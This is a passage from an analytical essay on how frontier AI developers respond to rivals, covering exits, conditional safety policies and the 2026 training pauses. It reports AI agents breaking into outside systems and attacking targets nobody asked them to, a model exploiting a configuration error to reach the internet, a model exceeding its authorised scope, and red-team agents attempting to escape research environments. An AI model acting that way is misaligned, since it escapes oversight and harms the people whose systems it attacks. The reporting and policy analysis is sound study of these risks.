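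Both explanations could be partly right, because 01.AI retreated in stages. In January 2025, Lee still planned to train models, though no larger than Yi-Lightning, the company's existing model. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI start-ups overhaul business models after DeepSeek's success* summarises later reporting that the company had stopped pre-training and was selling services based on DeepSeek's models. Cost may therefore explain the limit on model size, and the availability of cheap, open models may explain the end of pre-training. DeepSeek's price war in 2024 may also have contributed to the limit on size.

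The terms of the departure are in dispute. Yicai Global's *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team* cites sources who said Alibaba's cloud business had agreed a price for about 60 staff. Lee denied selling the team. The Chinese outlet 36Kr reported that 01.AI had laid the teams off, while Lee said people had chosen to continue their research in a joint laboratory.

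By mid-2026, 01.AI had about 240 employees and was adapting other developers' models for business customers, according to The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*. About half of its business came from outside China, and it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong in 2027.

Other Chinese start-ups partly withdrew for commercial reasons. Baichuan, for example, closed its financial services team in March 2025 to focus on medicine. By the end of that year, several of the start-ups known as China's "AI tigers" had stopped competing to build general-purpose models, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025).

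Two other start-ups, Zhipu (now called Z.AI) and MiniMax, raised new money by listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The following month, DIGITIMES forecast a severe shakeout among Chinese model start-ups because their losses were growing along with their revenue. By the summer, Moonshot was also planning to list in Hong Kong. Of the four start-ups that had left earlier, 01.AI has the clearest status in 2026, and it hasn't gone back to building its own models.

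### The cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Response | Days between | What it gave up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | ChatGPT | Code red, then Bard | Up to 21, then 68 | Other projects, perhaps some caution | Flawed launch, later recovery |
| ByteDance and Alibaba, 2025 | R1, or earlier DeepSeek releases | New models | 2 and 9 after R1 | Holiday time at Alibaba | Competition continued into 2026 |
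| OpenAI, January 2025 | R1 | Promise of earlier releases, then o3-mini | 7, then 11 | Nothing clear | o3-mini arrived as scheduled |
| Meta, 2025 | Poor reception of Llama 4 | Scale AI deal and hiring offers | About 70 | Billions of dollars | New laboratory |
| OpenAI, summer 2025 | Meta's offers | Counter-offers and higher pay | Weeks at most | Money | Dozens of researchers left for Meta or Thinking Machines |
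| OpenAI, December 2025 | Gemini 3 | Code red, then GPT-5.2 | 13, then 23 | Adverts, Pulse and agents, for a time | Adverts returned after 46 days |
| Inflection, 2024 | No single move | Deal with Microsoft | Unclear | Frontier models | Business software |
| Adept, 2024 | Cost of its own models | Deal with Amazon | Unclear | Its own general-purpose models | Smaller agent business |
| Character.AI, 2024 | No single move | Deal with Google | Unclear | Founders and some researchers | Entertainment service |
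| 01.AI, 2024–25 | Training costs, later DeepSeek | Teams moved to Alibaba | Unclear | First the largest models, then all pre-training | Business software |

The fastest responses used models, staff or money the company already had. A rival's release can therefore change a developer's priorities within two weeks, but its effect on the next large training run would take much longer to appear.

### What made exit possible

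Each of the four start-ups had a larger company willing to take its researchers. Such an offer can persuade a developer to leave even when it still has a reasonable chance of success. Suppose another year in the race would cost a start-up $400 million and give it a one-in-five chance of a prize worth $4 billion. Staying is worth $400 million on average after that cost, so the start-up should stay if leaving would bring nothing, but leave if a buyer offers $650 million.

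The start-ups also had other businesses to fall back on. In 2024, about 70 per cent of 01.AI's revenue came from corporate customers, and Character.AI already had a popular service. Renting its computing power also helped 01.AI, since a company that owns thousands of specialised chips has to find a use or a buyer for them.

These options may be least available to the developers whose exit would matter most. The CMA cleared Microsoft's deal partly because Inflection wasn't a significant competitor, according to *CMA clear Microsoft's hiring of former Inflection employees after phase 1 review* by CRA, a consultancy that worked on the case. Regulators would be much less likely to clear a similar deal between two leading developers.

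The exits also did not remove much effort from the race. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Alibaba all gained researchers. In Gan's model, a race with fewer developers is safer, but the model assumes that a developer that leaves takes its computing power with it. If its staff join a rival and its share of the chips goes to someone else, the reduction in risk could be much smaller.

### Giving up or gambling

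The four start-ups left when they fell behind, as some patent-race models predict. Google and Meta took more risk, as trailing players tended to do in the laboratory race. Google launched a chatbot with known faults after falling behind in 2022, and the risks Meta took after falling behind in 2025 were mainly financial.

Access to money explains the difference better than the size of the gap does. Google and Meta could pay for another attempt from their advertising profits. Adept would have had to ask investors, and Lee thought that spending more on chips was no way for a start-up to survive. Zhipu's case also supports this explanation. It lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, about 12 times its revenue of 191 million, and stayed in because investors kept funding it. But investors are more willing to fund a company they think can catch up, so the effects of money and race position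 are hard to separate.

OpenAI's code red fits neither prediction well, because the company was defending its lead in users while trying to recover its lead in test performance. Gemini 3 was ahead on some tests, but ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and was still the most popular chatbot. The cases also offer little evidence about how developers respond to a shared hazard, because the exits were commercial decisions, unlike the safety pauses of 2026.

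### The responses nobody reports

The press reports a code red but usually not a decision to ignore a rival. Suppose a developer sees 40 releases by rivals in a year. It ignores 36, makes small changes after three and declares an emergency after one. Anyone who collects cases from the press will probably find only the emergency and conclude that the developer reacts strongly to its rivals. In Gao's data, electronics manufacturers usually did not respond to a rival's move.

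Quiet exits are also easy to miss. In October 2024, KrASIA's *Two of China's AI tigers abandon pre-trained models to pursue app-driven growth* relayed a report that two of six leading Chinese start-ups had cut back their pre-training teams, but the report didn't name them. Companies have good reason to keep such a decision private while they are still hiring researchers and raising money. Exits that involve a famous founder or a large payment are therefore probably over-represented among known cases, which makes a buyer seem more necessary to an exit than it is.

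A fairer sample would start with every major release over several years and record what each rival did in the following three months, even if it did nothing. The release of Gemini 3 would then provide one case for OpenAI's code red and one for each developer that carried on as planned.

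## What developers have written about slowing down if rivals do

Companies seldom announce that they have ignored a rival, but some have said in advance how they would respond to one. Their executives have discussed slowing down together, and their safety policies include rules about competitors. A *conditional commitment* is a promise to be cautious only as long as rivals are too. These statements show what a company wants others to expect of it, which may differ from what it would do.

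### Two different answers at Davos

Hassabis and Amodei were responding to different ideas at the World Economic Forum in Davos, although Fudenberg and Koh present their remarks as a single exchange about a pause. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, Amodei was agreeing with Hassabis's suggestion in one panel that "a slightly slower pace" might be good. In another panel, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis about a pause to let regulation and society catch up, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Amodei therefore supported a slower pace, but not necessarily a pause.

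Hassabis agreed with Amodei that they couldn't pause alone, and said a pause would require international collaboration. Chang had asked about a case without this difficulty, in which everyone else was already willing to pause. In his answer, Hassabis didn't say what he would do if only three of four rivals agreed, or what proof he would want that they had stopped.

### OpenAI's rule about careless rivals

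Written policies have to deal with rivals that don't cooperate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A *High* capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A *Critical* capability creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model with a High capability. For a model with a Critical capability, it also requires safeguards during development.

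Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to lower these requirements if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then make the change only if:

- the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it;
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

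Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared. In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned only a rival that releases a dangerous system, but the framework also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it. OpenAI would find it much harder to confirm what safeguards a rival was using on an unreleased model.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions for formally adjusting the rules do not apply to this judgement. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but may summarise or redact it.

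The clause may not last, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent, which a less careful rival could avoid. In late September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new training practices.

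In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with Californian and European law. It makes no exception for when rivals are careless. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But OpenAI decides what level is acceptable, and it has up to 30 days after a material change to the policy to publish the change and its reasons, so a rival could learn of a lower standard a month after OpenAI adopts it.

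### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if development outran its safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says the policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

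The pledge was part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company could always revise. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones, and it did so in version 3.0 (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders judge both that the company is ahead in the race and that the danger is material. Version 3.0 also separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Version 3.4, in force from 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

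| | OpenAI, since April 2025 | Anthropic, since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Anthropic is ahead and the danger is material |
| **Effect** | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level | Anthropic delays development |
| **Who decides** | OpenAI's leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | Anthropic's leaders |
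| **What the company must publish** | An acknowledgement of the change; it must also share evidence that its safeguards are still stronger | Risk Reports, with redactions |

The table covers only these two companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have policies of their own, which may treat rivals differently.

Neither trigger in the table is a rival's decision to slow down, so a developer couldn't learn from either rule whether OpenAI or Anthropic would match its own pause. OpenAI's clause describes when OpenAI may become less careful, and Anthropic's describes when Anthropic may stop to let others catch up.

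### The case for conditional promises

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful companies would take the lead. That isn't inevitable, since in Gan's model one developer's restraint still reduces the risk, though by much less than a rule that binds everyone.

An unconditional promise may also be hard to believe. Anthropic's pledge lasted 29 months, and a rival that had counted on it lasting longer would have been wrong. A conditional promise is easier to keep, so a rival has more reason to expect the company to keep it.

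Conditional promises can also reduce how much trust developers need. In a one-off assurance game with the payoffs used earlier, a developer should be careful only if it is more than 67 per cent sure that its rival will be careful too.

In a hypothetical race lasting a year, payoffs build up evenly to 4 each if both developers are careful, 2 each if both go fast, and 3 for the fast one and 0 for the careful one if only one goes fast. Each developer could promise to be careful until it discovers that the other is going fast, and then go fast for the rest of the year. If discovery takes a month, a developer that keeps this promise against a fast rival averages 1.83 (0 for one month and 2 for eleven), which is 0.17 less than if it had gone fast from the start. If the rival makes and keeps the same promise, being careful brings 4, while going fast averages 2.08 (3 for one month and 2 for eleven).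 Being careful is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the rival will keep the promise is above 8 per cent. This threshold rises to 22 per cent if discovery takes three months, and to 40 per cent if it takes six.

### When two policies refer to each other

That calculation assumes that neither developer wrongly concludes that the other has broken the promise. If each has a 1 per cent chance of making that mistake in any month, and responds by going fast for the rest of the year, the arrangement has a 79 per cent chance of lasting the year. With a 5 per cent chance of a mistake each month, that falls to 29 per cent, even if both developers are honest. OpenAI's requirement to confirm a rival's behaviour rigorously would help prevent such mistakes, but checking takes time, and a developer that waits for certainty is exposed for longer if its rival really is cheating.

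Clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards can set off a similar chain. For example, firms A and B might both score 100 for their safeguards, with policies that let each drop to one point above a rival that appears weaker. If B falls to 60, A may drop to 61. B can see that A is still stronger, so B's clause does not let it drop further. OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than its rival would stop the decline in the same way.

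The result is different if each firm underestimates the other's safeguards by 10 points, perhaps because both keep some security measures secret. A thinks B is at 90, so it drops to 91. B then thinks A is at 81, so it drops to 82. Each response lowers safeguards by another nine points, and after ten responses the last firm to move is at 10, though neither set out to be careless. The decline would never start if each firm had to stay at least 10 points above its estimate of the other. OpenAI's clause specifies no such margin, so the outcome depends heavily on how accurate its information is.

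Small adjustments can also add up. Suppose a rival's careless release has raised the yearly risk of severe harm to 5 per cent, and OpenAI adds another half a percentage point because it decides that isn't a meaningful increase. If four other developers do the same, the risk rises to 7.5 per cent.

A clause like Anthropic's has a different weakness. Suppose A and B each promise to pause if the danger is high and they are at least three months ahead. If they are two months apart, neither has to pause, however high the danger. If A is five months ahead, it has to pause, but B can carry on. After two months, A's lead has shrunk to three months, and A can soon resume. These numbers are invented, but frontier developers are often only a few months apart, so such a promise would rarely require a long pause. It would require the least in a close race, when developers are under the most pressure to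 cut corners.

The two companies' actual clauses also work badly together. OpenAI's clause wouldn't require it to slow down if Anthropic did so under its own clause, but it would allow OpenAI to lower its safeguards if Anthropic released a dangerous model with weak ones. Either company can still choose to be more careful than its clause requires. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards.

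### Common standards instead of promises

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed rules that wouldn't depend on what a particular rival does. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want every developer to show it has sufficient safeguards before its models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. They argue that common standards would stop developers from falling behind because of their caution.

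Developers would need a shared way to measure capability. Altman and Brockman suggest *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own scores, but outsiders can't check them because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

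In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a law that would require a qualified third party to test models above a certain amount of computing power, and would let the government block the deployment of any that posed an unacceptable risk. Each developer would then have some assurance that its rivals couldn't gain customers by releasing models that failed the tests. But the power to block models would apply to deployment, so developers could still race to train unreleased models.

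## The pauses of 2026 and how rivals responded

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work on new models, although no law or agreement required it. Google and Meta kept releasing models during those months. The order of events matters because a company's slowdown can be a response to a rival's announcement only if it came afterward.

### August: OpenAI and Anthropic stop some training

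In July, both companies found that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the company said that more capable models are riskier to develop and test internally. It used the time to secure its research environments and monitor more of the activity in them.

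The slowdown was short. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later. The extra monitoring is a more lasting burden, but the technology journalist Heath (2026) explains that the overhead of about 20 per cent applies only to the computing that OpenAI monitors. If OpenAI monitored half of its internal use, the overall overhead would be about 10 per cent.

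Meta didn't slow its releases. It launched its open-weight model Muse Glimmer on 10 August, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026). The launch came eight days before OpenAI's announcement, so Meta wasn't responding to it.

Anthropic disclosed its own pause on 31 August. The company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause.

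Anthropic was the second to reveal a pause, but may not have been the second to pause. After OpenAI's announcement, Heath had asked whether Anthropic would slow down too. He suggested that Anthropic might be better at alignment (making models behave as intended), that its models might be less capable, or that it might have seen warning signs it hadn't discussed. If "several weeks" means at least three, and the pause was over when Anthropic disclosed it, the pause had begun by 10 August. Anthropic would then have slowed down before OpenAI's announcement, and so could not have been copying it.

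### Amodei's September essay and the replies

At a staff meeting, OpenAI's Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to a Bloomberg report relayed on 11 September in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

The next day, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to adopt pacing. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that in OpenAI's July incident a large group of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

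Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show researchers how a dangerous one might behave. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can now study that behavior. He argues that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, frontier developers would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't slow anyone down. It would help outsiders check whether a developer was keeping to an agreed pace, but no such agreement existed. Amodei noted that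 some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support.

Altman promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right", and Hassabis also endorsed the essay, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Musk did not promise any restraint himself. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, but said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

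Altman's reply is the clearest example of one developer matching another's commitment in 2026, though he had been thinking along similar lines before the essay appeared. It is less clear how much either company has delivered. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but the blogger Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers haven't given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

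AI developers kept releasing new products. International Business Times lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 and a new ChatGPT interface from OpenAI on 7 October, and a workplace agent from Google on 8 October. These launches don't necessarily conflict with the essay. Amodei had written that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress, and Haiku 5.5's main attraction was its running cost, about 75 per cent lower than its predecessor's.

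### OpenAI's wider pause

OpenAI paused much more of its work in September than it had in August. After a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

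OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, then fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

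OpenAI's pause began on about 20 September and was public by 25 September. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but disclosed this only on 23 October, so for three weeks a rival relying on public statements could have thought that OpenAI was still paused. OpenAI broke no promise by resuming, since it had never undertaken to stay paused until others joined. But if developers ever agree to pause together, they will need to report restarts at least as quickly as pauses.

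At the end of September, OpenAI also shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model didn't reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised. *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), from the newsletter Moveable Feed, calls this one of the clearest recent cases of a company slowing development because it couldn't trust a model's behaviour. But OpenAI did release another model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

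A developer that shelves a model loses sales, but its research needn't slow down. The developer can still use the model to help build the next one, unless its own rules forbid this.

### Google's releases

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, and initially limited access to it, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is sceptical of Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 releases between mid-October and 18 November, when Gemini 4 Neon came out. Google says Neon ranks first on a coding index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models.

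Training takes too long for Google to have built these models in response to the pauses. It could have brought their release dates forward, but there is no evidence that it did. Google also doesn't seem to have doubted that AI was starting to improve itself, which was one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google employee, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of this.

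### 30 November: a delay and a waiting period

Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. He wanted time to improve the model's security and alignment, and said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

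Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). It also fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make the models harder to steal. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. If so, the hold could cost the company more in the short term than the training delay, because it limits what Anthropic can sell now.

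Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for part of the delay. If that research shortened a four-month January run by 12 days, for example, the real delay would be 30 days instead of 42. Even the full six weeks is less than an eighth of the extra year Amodei had hoped for in September.

Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

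The comparison is apt because the wait slows research more when the new model is more useful. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did, a wait of *W* days delays the next model by about *W*(1 − 1/*s*) days. Anthropic's two-week wait would delay the next model by just over two days if the new model sped up research by a fifth, and by seven days if it doubled the speed. If models could build their own successors in three days, the wait would lengthen each generation to as much as 17 days. At present the rule probably delays Anthropic only a little, especially if the company would have spent part of the two weeks testing the model anyway.

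Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. In the example of a doubling in speed, that would delay the next model by 30 to 45 days. The waiting period is one of his five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, and a limit on models that pass set levels of capability without matching safeguards. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the essay gives no values for those levels and leaves them to an agency. Under his proposal, regulators could block training and internal use as well as public releases, which would close a gap in the law he had proposed earlier.

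Diario TI also reports that Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. A rival deciding whether to slow down therefore doesn't know whether Anthropic's pause will last into the spring.

Amodei objects to a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That is a reason not to pause alone, but it wouldn't apply to a pause that included those states. Amodei left open whether he would support a pause that included everybody, and Zvi wants him to say.

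### OpenAI's essay of the same day

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far a superintelligent system may surpass human intelligence, and said society could relax those limits as safety methods improve. They argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same.

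Altman and Brockman are unlikely to have written the essay in those few hours, so it probably wasn't a response to Amodei's delay, though OpenAI may have chosen to publish it that day to coincide with the delay. The proposal also required less of OpenAI in the short term. Anthropic had put off a training run due to start that month, while OpenAI proposed limits on future systems and announced no new delay. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

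The essay also said that OpenAI's September pause came at a "real competitive cost". That is plausible, but OpenAI gave no figure. One day's traffic or download numbers wouldn't measure the effect, because they also change with a rival's launch, a service failure or a school holiday. If ChatGPT's use fell by 3 per cent on the day Google released a model, the fall could reverse within a week and might have nothing to do with the pause, since customers never saw the models OpenAI had stopped training. Any competitive harm would appear months later, as a late release or customers lost over a whole quarter.

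### Has anyone matched Anthropic's delay?

On 1 December, Gangwar (2026) asked in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether any other developer would do the same. No rival is known to have done so by 3 December, when UA.News published its overview of the two companies' proposals.

Three days is too short to tell how rivals will respond, and a developer could postpone a training run without announcing it, as Anthropic did for part of November. But a six-week pause may be too short to change rivals' plans, since rivals respond almost not at all to a very small slowdown in Gan's baseline case.

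The effect of a delay also depends on who is ahead. If Neon put Google in the lead, Anthropic's delay can do little about the most dangerous models unless Google eventually delays too.

### Following rivals, fixing faults or choosing a cheap moment

Restraint may be spreading from one developer to another. Each company may instead be dealing with its own failures, or companies may announce restraint when they have little to lose. The steps developers took in 2026 differ in what came before them and whether anyone followed.

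| Step | After the company's own incident? | Length | Known match by a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Yes | Two weeks | Anthropic had probably paused already |
| Anthropic pauses some training and tests, August | Yes | Several weeks for training | None |
| Anthropic promises embedded evaluators, September | Partly, but mainly OpenAI's | Open-ended | OpenAI promised the same |
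| OpenAI pauses work on its top models, September | Yes | 11 days | None |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | After poor results in internal tests | Not announced | None |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | No, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | None by 3 December |

The companies' own failures best explain the August and September pauses. Each came after an incident, and OpenAI restarted once it had made repairs, without waiting for rivals to act. Two developers with similar faults would slow down at about the same time even if they ignored each other, which is enough to explain August. Anthropic's November delay fits less well because no incident preceded it, but a company that finds 18,000 security problems has a reason to stop and fix them before anything goes wrong.

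So far, promises about oversight have spread further than delays in training. The best evidence that restraint spreads is OpenAI's promise to accept evaluators. Amodei says good practices can also spread through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. This is his own account, and Zvi points out that candidates may praise a practice because they want the job. Amodei concedes that the effect is stronger when Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. A long delay by Anthropic could therefore make other companies less likely to follow its example.

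Some of the timing suggests that the companies gave up little by holding back. OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, so chips not used for training might have served customers instead. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its stock-market listing raised $81.3 billion. Critics also suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that suit it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that only rich developers could afford the lawyers needed to comply with the law Amodei proposes, so the leading companies would in effect write the rules. Amodei's proposal would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers this objection, but a company that caught up with the leaders would still face the rules.

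But developers didn't hold back only when they had little to lose. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. Anthropic moved staff away from making its models more capable just after Google had claimed first place in coding, one of the most valuable uses of AI. Even a step that requires little sacrifice can reduce the danger, as the waiting period would if AI began to do most of the research.

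January will test Anthropic's restraint better than the announcement did. If its security work is unfinished and it extends the delay while Google pulls ahead, it will have held back even though doing so hurt its competitive position. Starting on time would be harder to interpret, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the work was finished. If another developer delayed without having suffered a failure of its own or already planned to wait, that would be clear evidence that restraint spreads.

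## Governments, employees and investors as parties

A developer that slows down has to consider how governments, employees and shareholders will respond, as well as its rivals. A government can punish the developer for slowing down or require all developers to do the same. Employees can quit and shareholders can sell their shares if they dislike the company's choices.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

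Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but they later disagreed about how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the company's conditions, and in February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

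Altman soon announced that OpenAI had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network. He said the deal also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Anthropic therefore lost a customer by refusing, but its refusal did not keep frontier models off military systems.

Anthropic went to court twice because the Pentagon had used two separate legal designations. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. In the latest known ruling, on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.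 Anthropic said it was considering a further challenge.

The lost $200 million contract matters less to Anthropic than it once did. In July 2025, when the company's revenue was running at nearly $4.5 billion a year, the contract was worth about 16 days' revenue. By the end of October 2026, when revenue was running at $81 billion a year, it was worth less than one day's. The restriction on contractors could cost Anthropic more, since some may find it simpler to stop using Claude altogether.

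The dispute was about how a customer could use a model, but part of the court's reasoning could also matter to a developer that pauses development. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the designation depended on what the company did, not why. A government that relied on a developer's next model might likewise treat a delay as unreliability, whatever the reason.

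### The White House Accord and talks with China

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The companies can still decide how fast to train models and when to release them, so the accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model. Earlier that month, Trump had been sceptical of Amodei's call to slow down, so his signature doesn't indicate that the government wanted a slower pace.

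Four days before the signing, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two governments to discuss AI incidents, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China calls the dialogue simply an AI dialogue. The channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't oblige either to slow down.

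Many people in the United States worry that slowing down would help China. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI, and Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown across the United States would slow China too. Chinese developers make much of their progress by using algorithms that Americans discovered and by *distillation*, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. The paper estimates that the American lead is four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. If a six-month lead took 12 months to disappear, a six-week national pause would shorten it by about three weeks. The lead would probably shrink faster at first, because Chinese developers could still learn from models already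 on the market.

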